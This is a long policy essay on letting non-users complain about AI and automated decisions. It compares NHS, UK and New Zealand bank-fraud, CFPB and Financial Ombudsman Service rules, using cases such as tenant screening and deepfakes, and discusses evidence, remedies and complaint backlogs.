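In England, regulation 5 of the 2009 rules on NHS complaints allows complaints from patients and from anyone "affected, or likely to be affected" by what an NHS body did, failed to do or decided. If a hospital sends a man home too early and his daughter has to give up work to look after him, she can complain in her own right. Because of the words "likely to be affected", she could also complain before he leaves the hospital.

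Consent and confidentiality narrow the rule in practice. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Who can make a complaint and what consent do you need?* (2023, updated October 2026) explains how. If the daughter complains about her father's treatment and he refuses consent, the hospital can investigate only the issues that directly affect her. It cannot share information about him and should warn her that some of her concerns may go unanswered. The duty of confidentiality continues after he dies. If she then has no legal right to see his records, the hospital should still investigate but leave confidential information out of its reply.

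The NHS treats the right to complain and the right to see the records as separate questions. A similar rule would have let Carmen Arroyo, who spent months trying to prove she was entitled to her son's file, ask CoreLogic to check whether its record was correct. CoreLogic had good reason to be careful about releasing the file, but much less reason to require the same paperwork before checking its own record.

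### How banks came to answer to strangers

Bank fraud is the best recent example of financial complaint schemes opening up to non-customers. In an *authorised push payment* fraud, a criminal persuades someone to transfer money to an account the criminal controls. The victim is a customer of the sending bank but usually not of the receiving bank. For a long time victims could complain only about their own bank, although the receiving bank had opened the account and could see money moving quickly through it.

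The UK changed this first, in January 2019, by adding these victims to the FCA's list. They can now complain that the receiving bank did too little to prevent or respond to the fraud. New Zealand followed for payments made on or after 30 November 2025, and Australia on 12 March 2026, ahead of a wider scam scheme that will cover several industries. Salimbeni, Shackell and colleagues (2026), in *AFCA expands scam jurisdiction*, note that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) can also hear from people whom a bank records as customers because someone opened an account or took out credit in their name without their consent.

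The argument for the change is that a bank should answer for harm it could have stopped. The New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Guide on our expanded jurisdiction to consider complaints about receiving banks* (2026) gives two examples. In one, a man sends $50,000 to a scammer for goods advertised on Facebook. The receiving bank freezes the money within an hour of the report, but someone lifts the freeze by mistake the next day and the money is moved into cryptocurrency and lost. In the other, a company pays $20,000 a month to a fake broker. The broker's bank had received numerous confirmed fraud reports about the account more than three months before the first payment, and its own policy required it to restrict the account immediately, but it did nothing. The scheme might recommend compensation in both cases, even though the victim's own bank did nothing obviously wrong.

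The main objection is that a bank has a contract with its customers and hardly any legal duties to anyone else. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme accepts this, stating that its wider jurisdiction creates no new duty of care to non-customers and that banks' existing obligations to them are limited. However, its rules require it to decide what is fair in all the circumstances, taking account of good industry practice as well as the law. In the fake broker example, much of the case against the bank is that it failed to follow its own fraud policy. An AI ombudsman could use a developer's published safety policies in the same way, though this might tempt developers to publish vaguer ones.

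Privacy is another difficulty, because the evidence concerns somebody else's account. In New Zealand, the receiving bank generally removes other people's personal details before handing over information. The scheme takes the material in confidence and does not show it to the complainant, but may give them a summary. This protects the account holder, who could be innocent, but the complainant must trust a decision based on documents they cannot read.

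There is little evidence yet about how many such complaints to expect. On 30 June 2026, seven months after the New Zealand rule took effect, the scheme wrote that it was only "beginning to receive" them. This suggests that there have been few so far, but seven months is too short to show that numbers will stay low, because a victim first has to discover the fraud and then give the bank a chance to respond.

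### The four cases under each rule

Imagine three AI ombudsmen, each of which copies one of these rules.

A list like the FCA's would cover only some rejected tenants. Its entry for people on whom a company holds credit information would probably fit a tenant refused over a poor credit score, but not Mikhail Arroyo, whose problem was a shoplifting charge. A rule that named "people whom a member's product has screened" would cover both. Under the NHS wording, CoreLogic could reply that the landlord's decision, not its own report, had affected Arroyo, which resembles the argument that succeeded in the Second Circuit. An ombudsman should examine that argument after seeing the evidence, not let a company use it to block the complaint.

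A person shown in a sexual deepfake is in much the same position as a victim of payment fraud. In both cases a company's customer has used its service to harm a stranger, and the company knows things about that customer that it can't freely disclose. The FCA's list has no entry for people shown in deepfakes, but one could be modelled on the receiving-bank rule and cover "people depicted". The NHS wording is broader, because it would also let a girl complain about a tool after learning that a classmate has been using it on photographs of her friends.

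Her age raises another problem. Under the NHS rule, a parent can complain for a child only if the NHS body is satisfied that there are reasonable grounds for the child not to complain herself. This restriction is useful because some fifteen-year-olds would rather complain alone than have their parents see the picture.

The FCA's rule on politically exposed persons comes closest to fitting the Munich publishers, who wanted to correct a false description. But it covers only individuals, and a firm might also be too large to use the ombudsman. A rule for a named group would work if it were worded to cover a "person or firm". The publishers would probably qualify under the NHS wording, since "person" in English legislation normally includes a company. Customers whom the summary had scared away might qualify too, and the ombudsman would then have to decide how remote an effect still counts.

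The cyclist in Miami Beach would do worst under the FCA's list, because it deliberately excludes the other party to a road accident. A scheme could instead accept complaints from anyone a driverless car injures or endangers, much as the TIO hears complaints from people whose land a carrier enters. The NHS wording would also allow the cyclist to complain without first having to show that the Waymo was at fault.

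### What a wide rule costs

For non-users, the general test seems the best starting point. The other approaches all require someone to predict who will be harmed, and with AI those predictions are likely to be poor. A scheme could publish examples alongside the test to help people recognise their own situation. It could also copy the FCA's guidance that a firm unsure whether a business, charity or trust is eligible should treat it as eligible and leave the ombudsman to decide.

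A wider rule on who may complain could bring a flood of complaints, but none of these schemes offers a clean measure of the increase. A narrow rule can also produce unnecessary complaints. In Australia, the Department of Infrastructure's *Improving the telecommunications powers and immunities framework* (2021) found that ten days was too short for larger landowners to assess a carrier's plans, so some objected automatically to gain time. The government proposed giving twenty days' notice rather than reducing the number of people who could object.

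A complaint channel for AI harms would still need some limit, because a popular chatbot affects almost everyone a little. One reasonable limit is to require that a particular event or output had a real effect on the complainant. Someone who merely noticed that a chatbot had defamed a stranger would not qualify, but the channel could keep their submission as an incident report without having to issue a decision.

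Duplicate claims are easier to manage. A fraud victim may blame both banks, just as a tenant may blame both the landlord and the screening company. New Zealand's banks have agreed on a protocol for cases within their industry code, under which the sending bank answers the whole complaint, including the part about the receiving bank. If the victim is still unhappy, the ombudsman can examine either bank or both. A similar arrangement would help tenants, but landlords and software companies have no shared code that would make them cooperate. Companies may also resist answering for each other's faults. Members of the Internet Association of Australia, who sell internet access over other companies' networks, object to being held responsible for faults they can't repair and to paying the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman's fees for them. A small landlord might likewise object to being held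 responsible for a faulty screening tool.

If people who do not use an AI system may complain about it, the company has to respond and perhaps hand over evidence, but they still have to show that the company did something wrong. A rule that lets many people complain is therefore less threatening to companies than it first appears. For the same reason, it can disappoint complainants, as Article 85 of the AI Act does when no duty covers the harm.

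### Complaining for someone else, or for many people

Many of those harmed will need help to complain. An NHS patient can authorise anyone to complain for them, including a friend, a lawyer or a member of parliament. The FCA's rule is similar, and the representative does not have to be eligible to complain personally. Companies can represent people for a fee, which creates problems when they submit large numbers of cases.

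Deciding who may complain is harder when the harmed person cannot give permission. The NHS lets someone complain on behalf of an adult who lacks capacity, but the ombudsman advises NHS organisations to check that the representative has a legitimate interest in the person's welfare and no conflict of interest. If the organisation concludes that the representative is not acting in the person's best interests, it must stop handling the complaint and explain why in writing. These checks address CoreLogic's concern that a stranger might pose as a helpful relative, without requiring a seal to be visible on a photocopy.

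If the same tool rejected a thousand tenants, each could complain separately, but they would repeat the same technical argument a thousand times. It would be more efficient for one body to argue the common point and for each tenant to show only their own loss. But groups need time to organise. In one of the TIO's case studies, an owners' corporation, which represents the owners in a shared building, could not meet before the deadline for objecting.

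Organisations can also complain about harm to themselves. Schemes usually limit the size of organisations that can complain because large companies can afford lawyers, but the TIO's land disputes show that a scheme does not have to apply these limits to outsiders. In *State of Queensland v Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman*, the landowner was a state government, which had objected to Optus running fibre-optic cables through another carrier's conduits on its property. It went to court over how the TIO had handled its objections. A free scheme should probably not spend much of its time on complainants like this one.

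An organisation that has not been harmed may still know more than any single victim. EU data protection law lets a non-profit group complain for someone who has authorised it, and lets each country decide whether such groups can also complain without anyone's authorisation. Complaints without authorisation matter for people who don't know a system has harmed them, since they can't authorise anybody.

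The UK has a procedure designed for this, the *super-complaint*. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, consumer bodies designated by the government can complain to the competition authority that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. They do not need to name a victim. The authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, saying what, if anything, it will do. Financial services and payments have their own versions. In September 2016 the consumer group Which? made a super-complaint arguing that banks did too little for people whom fraudsters had tricked into transferring money. The regulators' later work helped produce the rule on receiving banks.

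A super-complaint can warn of a problem, but it can't provide a remedy such as getting someone's money back. It also depends on a few organisations having the staff and evidence to write one. Still, a body like EPIC or noyb could build a case about a screening tool or chatbot that no individual could, and super-complaints come with a deadline for a public answer, which most routes open to non-users lack.

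The version in the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to what non-users need, because it covers significant harm to "members of the public" as well as to users of online services. Eligible organisations can complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom can accept a complaint about a single company only if it considers the matter particularly important or the number of people affected particularly large. It might therefore accept a complaint about a single deepfake tool on the grounds of importance alone. It would be harder to show that the tool had affected enough people, because many of them may not know the images exist.

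## Establishing what happened and settling the case

Once a scheme has accepted a complaint, someone has to find out what happened, which can be hard even with a simple system and a single decision. For example, a landlord refused Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail after CoreLogic's screening tool found a shoplifting charge. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) suggests that a court had already dismissed the charge by then, but a case summary in Justia's *Landlord - Tenant Opinion Summaries* puts the dismissal later. CoreLogic's record was out of date if the charge had already been dismissed. If the charge was still pending, as the appeal court also understood, the record was accurate, and the complaint is instead about a landlord who turned someone away over an unproven charge.

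### Four obstacles to redress

Someone who wants redress has to notice the harm, find the right place to complain, collect evidence and get a useful decision, and AI can make each of these steps harder.

The city of Pittsburgh began using an algorithm to predict crime in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Unfair treatment is also hard to notice one case at a time. Software at iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, and each of them saw only their own rejection. One woman found out when she applied again with a later date of birth and the company offered her an interview. A tenant can't try this, because a screening report needs a real identity.

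Finding the right place to complain may take several attempts. In 2019 some customers said that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men with similar finances, and one husband wrote that "no appeal worked". New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination, but not until 2021. Those customers knew which card they were complaining about, while a rejected tenant has to choose whether to complain to the landlord, the screening company or whoever supplied the data.

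Someone else usually holds the evidence that a harmed person needs. Teachers in Houston suspected that an algorithm had rated their work unfairly, but its developer, the SAS Institute, treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired, and the school district settled. An organization may also deny the problem. When a woman described a troubling conversation with a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, one of the association's vice-presidents publicly accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it.

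Even a favourable decision can come too late. In 2020, UK exam boards withdrew grades assigned by an algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead, but some students had already lost university places.

A complaint channel can do most about the evidence, because it can ask the company questions that the complainant can't.

### What the form should ask

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, debt collectors and credit reporting companies, has an online complaint form. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB soliciting comments on how to improve consumer response intake form* (2026), the form asks for a description of the problem, the key facts, the outcome the person wants, contact and account information, and details of the company. A non-user has no account information to give but can answer the rest. A form for AI complaints could ask for the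 following:

| Question | What Arroyo could have answered in 2016 |
|---|---|
| When did it happen? | April 2016 |
| Which organisation made the decision or published the material? | WinnResidential, which manages the building |
| What was the decision or output? | It refused to let her son move in with her |
| What harm followed? | He could not live with the person who was going to care for him |
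| Was AI involved: yes, perhaps, or don't know? | Don't know |
| What would put things right? | A new decision, and a copy of the record behind the old one |
| May the companies share the relevant records with this channel? | Yes, as her son's conservator |

The complaint form should let people attach any evidence they have, such as a refusal letter, a screenshot or a web address. If a chatbot gave a false answer, the exact wording of the question helps, because a slightly different question may produce a different answer.

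The companies have to supply the rest. WinnResidential could say which employee saw the screening report, whether that person read anything beyond the words "Record(s) Found", and which offences the company had told the tool to flag. CoreLogic could identify the software version, the record it found, and the details it used to match that record to Mikhail, and could provide the log of what it sent. The channel needs information from both companies because explaining the refusal requires both the record and the landlord's settings.

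Consent is easiest to collect at the start of a complaint. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman offers NHS organisations a sample consent form for complaints that involve several bodies, and a tenant could use a similar form to let the landlord and the screening company discuss her case. The Ombudsman also tells NHS organisations to store complaint papers separately from medical records. Screening companies should likewise keep complaints separate from applicants' screening records, so that the next landlord doesn't see that an applicant once complained.

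The complainant should not have to prove that AI was involved. The channel can ask the landlord, who can check the contract or phone the supplier. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service takes a similar approach when someone says they are not the person who owes a debt. According to its *Debt collecting*, the service asks the business for evidence that it is pursuing the right person, including how it traced them and what it did to check.

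If people could complain without identifying the software involved, the channel would receive many complaints about ordinary human mistakes. It could pass these on once the company had replied, which is less harmful than rejecting a tenant's complaint because she could not identify the software. But a company has a reason to answer "no AI" if that answer ends the complaint. The channel should therefore ask what software the company used and what the software did, and decide for itself whether it counts as AI.

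### How long to keep the records

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require companies that provide or deploy the high-risk systems it lists to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would have been too short for Arroyo, who learned of the shoplifting charge eight months after the refusal. California, by contrast, has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The Financial Ombudsman Service can normally consider complaints about events up to six years old.

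A sensible minimum is to keep the record of a decision for as long as someone can still complain about it. For a decision about a tenant, the record would be a small file containing the information the landlord entered, the output, the settings, the software version, the final decision and who made it. The company could delete the much larger technical logs sooner, but it should stop deleting anything relevant once a complaint arrives.

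Saving the output matters most for systems built on language models. If a landlord asked a chatbot to rank applicants and the developer has since replaced the model, rerunning the applications shows only how the new model ranks them. Even the same model may rank them differently the second time. An investigator could run the old version fifty times to see how often the complainant comes last, but only if that version still exists.

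Keeping records for years puts the people it is meant to help at risk, because it leaves landlords with files on everyone they rejected. Allowing only complaint-handling staff to see these files would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Companies also need a reason to keep records that would embarrass them. The European Commission once proposed a law that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, but withdrew it in February 2025. The EU's new product liability rules partly serve the same purpose. They cover software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. If a company withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective. These rules could help a cyclist hit by a driverless car, but not a rejected tenant, because they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data. If a landlord has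 deleted a tenant's screening report, an ombudsman could similarly presume that the report would have supported the tenant's complaint.

### Forward, investigate or remove

A channel can forward a complaint to the company and wait for a reply, as the CFPB does. It can investigate and decide who is right, as the Financial Ombudsman Service does. Or it can require the company to act immediately and consider any dispute afterward, as the laws on removing intimate images do.

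| | Forwarding | Investigation | Removal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free to the complainant; the company pays for its own reply | Free to the complainant; the firm usually pays a case fee | Free to the complainant; other people may lose lawful material |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Often months | Hours or days |
| Remedy | Whatever the company offers | Whatever the ombudsman finds fair | The material disappears, at least for a while |
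| What anyone learns about the cause | The company's own explanation | A reasoned finding based on evidence from both sides | Very little |

According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), 97% of the complaints the bureau forwarded to companies in 2025 were sent within a day. A company has 15 days to reply, or up to 60 if it says it needs longer, and 99.6% of complaints got a reply on time. Some people who complained said they had lost apartments or jobs because of errors on their credit reports.

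Companies closed 51% of complaints about consumer reports, which include credit reports and background checks, with only an explanation. They reported giving relief other than money, such as a corrected record, in 40% of cases, and paid money in 0.02%. The 40% figure is uncertain because the CFPB later found that companies had defined relief differently. It has since issued a manual to standardise the definitions.

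A tenant may also have to wait before the 15 days begin. The CFPB now tells people to dispute a credit reporting error with the reporting company before complaining. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* points out that the CFPB's new notice largely follows a proposal from an industry group. The CFPB's reason is that US law already provides a dispute procedure, and some credit repair firms were using the portal to avoid it. A dispute normally takes up to 30 days. Adding the 15 days for a reply, a tenant could wait six weeks, or three months if the company uses the full 60 days, and few landlords will hold a flat that long. Arroyo would also have had to dispute a record that CoreLogic would not show her.

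The CFPB forwards a complaint to the company but does not decide who is right, so the process reveals only what the company chooses to write in reply. Outsiders could once compare that reply with the complainant's own account, but Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, reports that the CFPB has stopped publishing these accounts, which had informed several ProPublica stories.

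An investigation by the Financial Ombudsman Service is slower and costs more. The firm first has eight weeks to answer the complaint itself. An investigator then collects evidence from both sides and proposes an outcome. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision, which binds the firm if the complainant accepts it. In 2024/25 firms paid £650 for each case after the first few, whether they won or lost. This fee gives firms a reason to settle weak complaints cheaply, but also to answer good ones before they reach the ombudsman.

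For a tenant, the closest equivalent to an image-removal request is a US rule on identity theft. If someone sends a credit reporting company proof of identity and an official identity theft report, the company must block the disputed entries within four business days. It can restore them if it later finds that the claim was false. The underlying assumption is that hiding a genuine debt for a few weeks does less harm than leaving a false one visible. However, the rule also gives people with genuine debts an incentive to claim that a thief ran them up, and blocking an entry does not establish how it got there.

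Screening companies could similarly leave a disputed criminal record out of new reports until they had checked it. Landlords would object, with some reason, that they might accept a tenant whose record turned out to be correct. A milder rule would keep the record visible but require the landlord to hold the flat for three or four days while the screening company checked the name, date of birth and court outcome. That would not have settled Arroyo's complaint about a pending charge, but it would catch the simplest errors before someone else signed the lease.

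These methods work best in sequence. A tenant, for example, needs a quick hold on the decision, then a reply from the company, and an investigation only if the reply doesn't resolve the matter. If complaints were only forwarded to the company, it would decide the hardest cases itself. Investigating every complaint would waste months on simple errors such as a misspelt name.

### When the company says it does not know the complainant

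Under the CFPB's rules, a company can return a complaint as "Incorrect company" if it has never had a commercial relationship with the person. This makes sense when a bank receives a complaint meant for another bank, but it could also block complaints from non-users, who may have no commercial relationship with the company they are complaining about.

In practice the check is looser than it sounds. Hardly anyone signs up with a credit reporting company, yet companies gave an explanation or relief in about nine in ten of the consumer reporting complaints they received. Having a file on someone usually seems to be enough. The most common complaint about debt collectors comes from people who say they do not owe the debt, so strangers pass the check there too. Arroyo could probably have passed it as well, because CoreLogic had produced a report on her son, but the company could have returned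 her complaint as coming from an unauthorised third party.

People are most at risk of having their complaints returned when the company has no record of them. The developer of a chatbot that a landlord used to rank applicants may never have recorded the applicants' names. The company behind an image tool used to make a deepfake may have a record of the account that uploaded the photograph but not of the person in it. A channel that copied the CFPB's check would let both companies return the complaint by truthfully saying they could not confirm a relationship with the person. The CFPB reviews returned complaints, but its published summaries of what people complained about cover only cases in which the company confirmed a relationship, so a non-user's complaint can be missing from that evidence too.

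Some companies may never receive the complaint. In its *Compliance Coffee Break Recap*, the law firm Hudson Cook advises that only a limited group of supervised financial institutions must join the CFPB's portal, and lists technology providers among those that may want to decline. This is reasonable advice for a technology supplier that doesn't sell to the public, but that supplier may be the only one that can explain what its software did.

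In the UK, someone asked to repay a debt they don't owe can have the Financial Ombudsman Service decide their complaint. In August 2023 the debt collector Capquest asked a man, whom the ombudsman calls Mr W, to repay a debt that was not his. He had successfully disputed the same debt a few years earlier, but another company had since bought it and hired Capquest to collect it. Mr W could complain because Capquest was asking him for money, whereas someone who only opens a letter addressed to a previous resident usually cannot.

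He went to the ombudsman service on 30 January 2024. Capquest said it had never received a complaint from him, investigated, and closed the accounts on 27 February. He got the result he most needed in four weeks. He also wanted compensation for the stress, because his work depended on a clean credit record, and the dispute over compensation continued into 2025.

An investigator proposed that Capquest pay Mr W £50, because it should have checked that it had the right man before demanding payment. Capquest thought this unnecessary and Mr W thought it too little. The ombudsman then awarded nothing. A credit reference agency had given Capquest the address, and Mr W had the same first name, surname and date of birth as the real debtor. The ombudsman thought Capquest had reasonably relied on this, and found no evidence that Capquest had put the debt on Mr W's credit file.

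Forwarding might have closed the accounts just as quickly, but it would probably not have established which details matched. The published decision names Capquest but not the credit agency, so other people whom that agency has confused with someone else can't learn much from it. Mr W at least got the agency's name and complained to it.

The ombudsman's reasoning would be troubling if a scheme applied it to AI unchanged. A landlord could say that the screening report looked reasonable, leaving the tenant to pursue a developer she has never dealt with. But landlords have had plenty of warning that matching by name goes wrong. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* reports that researchers have found hundreds of federal lawsuits over screening systems that matched applicants to other people's records. It would be better for the scheme to consider how often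 the tool is known to make this kind of mistake, how much harm results, and how easily the landlord could have checked, which can be as simple as asking the applicant whether the record is hers.

### Dividing the blame

US courts have differed on how much responsibility a screening company bears. The screening company SafeRent argued, much as CoreLogic did, that the landlord made the final decision. According to Fortune, the judge let the claims go ahead after the tenants' lawyers and the Justice Department argued that the algorithm still played a role in access to housing. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must face claims that its software unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies.

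These rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. SafeRent and Workday failed to end their cases early, whereas CoreLogic won after a lengthy trial, according to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026). The products also differ, since CrimSAFE flagged records under criteria the landlord had chosen, while SafeRent gave the landlord a score.

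In practice, a score can determine the decision. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* describes a study with simulated screening reports in which landlords relied mainly on the score and gave less weight to the underlying data, even though that data often included important context, such as a court's dismissal of a charge. A developer who knows this can't fairly argue that a careful landlord would have read the details, though a landlord who ignores them is still partly to blame.

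An ombudsman can find more than one party at fault. Suppose a tenant-screening tool still lists a charge three months after a court dismissed it. The landlord has set the tool to flag charges as well as convictions, and a leasing agent refuses to read the court letter that the applicant brings. The developer should correct the record and find out why its updates are slow. The landlord should reconsider the setting and tell staff to read what applicants give them. The applicant would have got the flat if the agent had read the letter, but blaming only the agent would leave the other two mistakes in place for the next applicant.

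Compensation is harder to divide between the companies, and the tenant should not have to wait while they argue. Many legal systems let someone injured by several parties recover the full amount from any one of them, which can then seek a share from the others. The ombudsman in Mr W's case took a related approach, treating Capquest as responsible for how it exercised the debt owner's rights. An AI scheme could require the landlord to pay the tenant, then let the landlord claim from the screening company. A small landlord might reasonably complain that its contract with the screening company rules out such a claim, so the scheme would need power over both.

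The person most to blame may be the least able to repair the harm. A student who makes a deepfake of a classmate is mainly at fault, but only the platform can remove the copies it hosts, and only the developer can stop the tool from producing more. Neither step should wait for a decision about who deserves punishment.

### Remedies that suit a non-user

The best remedy for a non-user depends on whether the harm is a wrong record, a wrong decision, a damaging output or an irreversible loss.

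*Correction* means fixing the record and telling those who received the wrong version. Mr W's first dispute succeeded, but whoever later bought the debt evidently did not receive the correction. US law lets a person who has had an error corrected ask the reporting company to notify anyone who received the report for housing purposes in the previous six months. A complaint channel could make these notices automatic.

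Corrections can also reach people who never complained. In 2020 Finland's National Bureau of Investigation used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse, without proper privacy safeguards. Few of the people affected could have known to complain, but the country's data protection ombudsman ordered that they be told and that Clearview erase their data.

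*Re-decision* means that someone considers the application again, ideally a person who has the authority to disagree with the software and has not already defended the first result. It works well for a job that is still open but badly for a flat that someone else has rented. Mary Louis, the tenant who sued SafeRent, had a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years, a housing voucher and a co-signer with a high credit score. After her rejection, she moved to a home that cost $200 more, in a less desirable area. A landlord could not fairly evict the new tenant to make room for her, but could offer her the next suitable flat without another screening fee.

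*Removal* is the right remedy when the output itself causes the harm, as with a deepfake or a false search summary. It should cover close variants, because the Munich publishers found similar claims after Google's first response. A court or ombudsman may need a private copy as evidence, so removal from public view should come before permanent deletion.

*Compensation* is the remaining remedy when the opportunity has gone or the harm is physical, as it may be for a cyclist hit by a driverless car. The amounts vary widely. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family it had wrongly accused of benefits fraud with the help of an algorithm, while the investigator in Mr W's case proposed £50. For a tenant, a scheme could start with costs she can document, such as application fees, temporary accommodation and higher rent. If the extra $200 Louis paid in rent was monthly, it came to $2,400 over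 a year, not counting distress or having to live somewhere she would not have chosen.

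## Keeping up with the volume

Every remedy depends on someone having time to look at the case. When a scheme receives more complaints than it can handle, a backlog forms that can last for years after the surge.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints a month, closes 1,000 and has no backlog. Arrivals then rise by 20% for a year. The backlog grows by 200 complaints a month and reaches 2,400 after twelve months, which is 2.4 months' work. When arrivals drop back to 1,000, the backlog stays at 2,400 because the office closes only as many complaints as it receives. If the office then hires enough people to close 10% more, the backlog shrinks by 100 a month and takes two years to clear.

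Hiring sooner helps a great deal:

| End of | People waiting if extra staff start in year 2 | People waiting if extra staff start in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Year 2 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 |

The office pays for 24 months of extra staff either way. In practice the gain would be smaller, because new investigators need training and managers rarely know in the first month that a surge will last.

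An office that handles complaints strictly in the order they arrive also spreads the delay across many people. With the later hiring, nearly all of the 38,400 people who complain over the three years have to wait, although the surge added only 2,400 complaints.

A non-user's evidence may also be deleted while they wait. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and that period will have passed for a tenant who takes two months to complain, gives the company eight weeks to reply and then waits 2.4 months in the queue. The body handling the complaint can automatically send the company a letter on the day the complaint arrives, telling it to preserve its records, at almost no cost.

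### Two surges in British finance

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received about 400,000 complaints about payment protection insurance (PPI) in 2013/14, more than three-quarters of its new cases. PPI was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job, but banks sold it to many people who could never have claimed. Claims management companies, which pursue compensation for a share of the money, brought many of the cases. The surge lasted most of a decade, and the regulator set a deadline of August 2019 for complaints.

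The latest surge concerns commission that lenders paid car dealers for arranging loans, often without the buyer knowing much about it. These complaints helped raise the Service's new cases to 305,918 in 2024/25, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The number of people waiting doubled that year, from 80,903 to 163,393. In 2025/26 new cases fell by 30%, to 214,872, and the Service closed 224,261. But 157,990 people were still waiting at the end of March 2026, only 3% fewer than a year earlier.

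More staff could not have cleared most of that queue. The Service could not make progress on 92,956 cases, mainly about motor finance, because the courts and the FCA had not settled how to treat them. The Supreme Court ruled on the commissions in August 2025, but other legal and regulatory matters stayed open longer than the Service had expected. The remaining 65,034 cases were about three and a half months' work at the previous year's pace. Someone deciding whether to hire investigators needs to know how many cases are in each group, which a single backlog figure would hide.

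The Service had also planned to close 270,000 cases in 2025/26 but fell short by more than 45,000. This was partly because of the motor finance delays, but the Service also received fewer simple complaints, and more people asked for an ombudsman's decision after an investigator had given a view. The cost per case rose from £1,029 to £1,174. Weak complaints are often quick to close, so keeping them out cuts the workload by a smaller share than it cuts the number of cases.

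### What the fee kept out

Since April 2025 the Service has charged claims management companies, law firms and other professional representatives £250 for each case they bring after the first ten in a year. They get £175 back if the complainant wins. People who complain for themselves, or with help from friends and family, pay nothing.

Cases brought to the Financial Ombudsman Service by professional representatives fell from 152,772 to 51,253 in a year. Their share of new cases fell from 50% to 24%, although the Service's headline figure is 18%. It is hard to tell whether the fee removed weak complaints or deterred good ones.

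Some of the missing cases were clearly weak. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports that the share of represented cases that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%. Unaffordable lending was the worst area before the fee. Representatives brought the vast majority of the 71,682 complaints about it in 2024/25, and almost half of the complaints produced no result.

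But the share of complaints the Service upheld fell from 34% to 30%, when it should have risen if the fee had mainly removed weak complaints. The fall doesn't show that good complaints disappeared either, because the mix of cases changed so much, with far fewer about credit cards and car loans.

The case totals give a rough idea of whether people who lost their representative complained on their own instead. Cases without a professional representative rose by about 10,000, while represented cases fell by about 100,000. Complaints about motor finance commission fell by about 49,000 after the FCA said it was planning to consult on a compensation scheme. Even if representatives would have brought all of those, roughly 40,000 of the lost cases remain unexplained. Some should never have been brought, and others probably belonged to people who needed help to complain and could no longer find it,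 but the totals don't show how many there were of each.

A fee like this would hit non-users harder than bank customers. A claims company can absorb £250 if it expects a share of a £5,000 payout, but there is no payout to share when someone gets a deepfake removed or a criminal record corrected. Help would have to come free from charities and law clinics, and a scheme that charged them too would lose many of the complaints it was set up to hear.

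### Checking whether a case is ready

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (August 2026) confirmed a new registration stage, in which staff will check that a case contains the core information before it goes to an investigator. Formal rules will wait for a consultation on case fees, but the Service planned to start pilots in October with complaints about fraud and scams.

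Missing information delays cases. When information arrives late, a case takes over three weeks longer on average to reach a first assessment. In about 500 cases a year, the Service asks for more information at least ten times, and more than a fifth of cases go back from investigation to an earlier stage. The Service intends to ask for the same amount of information earlier, but about a quarter of people in a YouGov survey said that earlier requests could make them less likely to pursue a complaint.

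A registration stage for AI complaints should ask a rejected tenant only for things she can know. If the landlord's or the screening company's records are missing, the case should go ahead and the delay should count against them.

On 1 October 2026, the Service also gained wider powers to dismiss complaints. One new ground is that the complainant has suffered no financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The draft had said "material" financial loss, but the Service dropped the word after accepting that a small loss can matter a lot to someone on a low income.

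Another ground covers people who behave abusively or unreasonably. It could save staff from a few exhausting cases, but it should be used with care. Just under half of the 134 final warnings the Service gave about behaviour in 2024/25 concerned complainants it had identified as vulnerable, while only 10% of all complainants that year were recorded as vulnerable. Staff may simply notice vulnerability more often in people they deal with at length, but the gap is large enough to worry about. Someone who has been sent back and forth between a landlord and a software company for months may also be angry by the time they complain.

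### Six million complaints in the United States

The CFPB forwards complaints instead of investigating them, so it can handle far more. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019, about 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. In 2025, 88% were about credit reports and other consumer reports, but complaints about everything else also grew roughly fourfold between 2019 and 2025, to about 829,000.

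These figures matter for AI complaints because most of the people complaining are doing so about a company that keeps a file on them for someone else's use. A rejected tenant is in the same position. A complaint channel for people judged by automated systems could grow in the same way.

One person can account for several of the complaints in these numbers. Someone with one wrong entry on their credit reports can use a single session to complain about all three national credit bureaus and the lender that supplied the entry, which makes four complaints.

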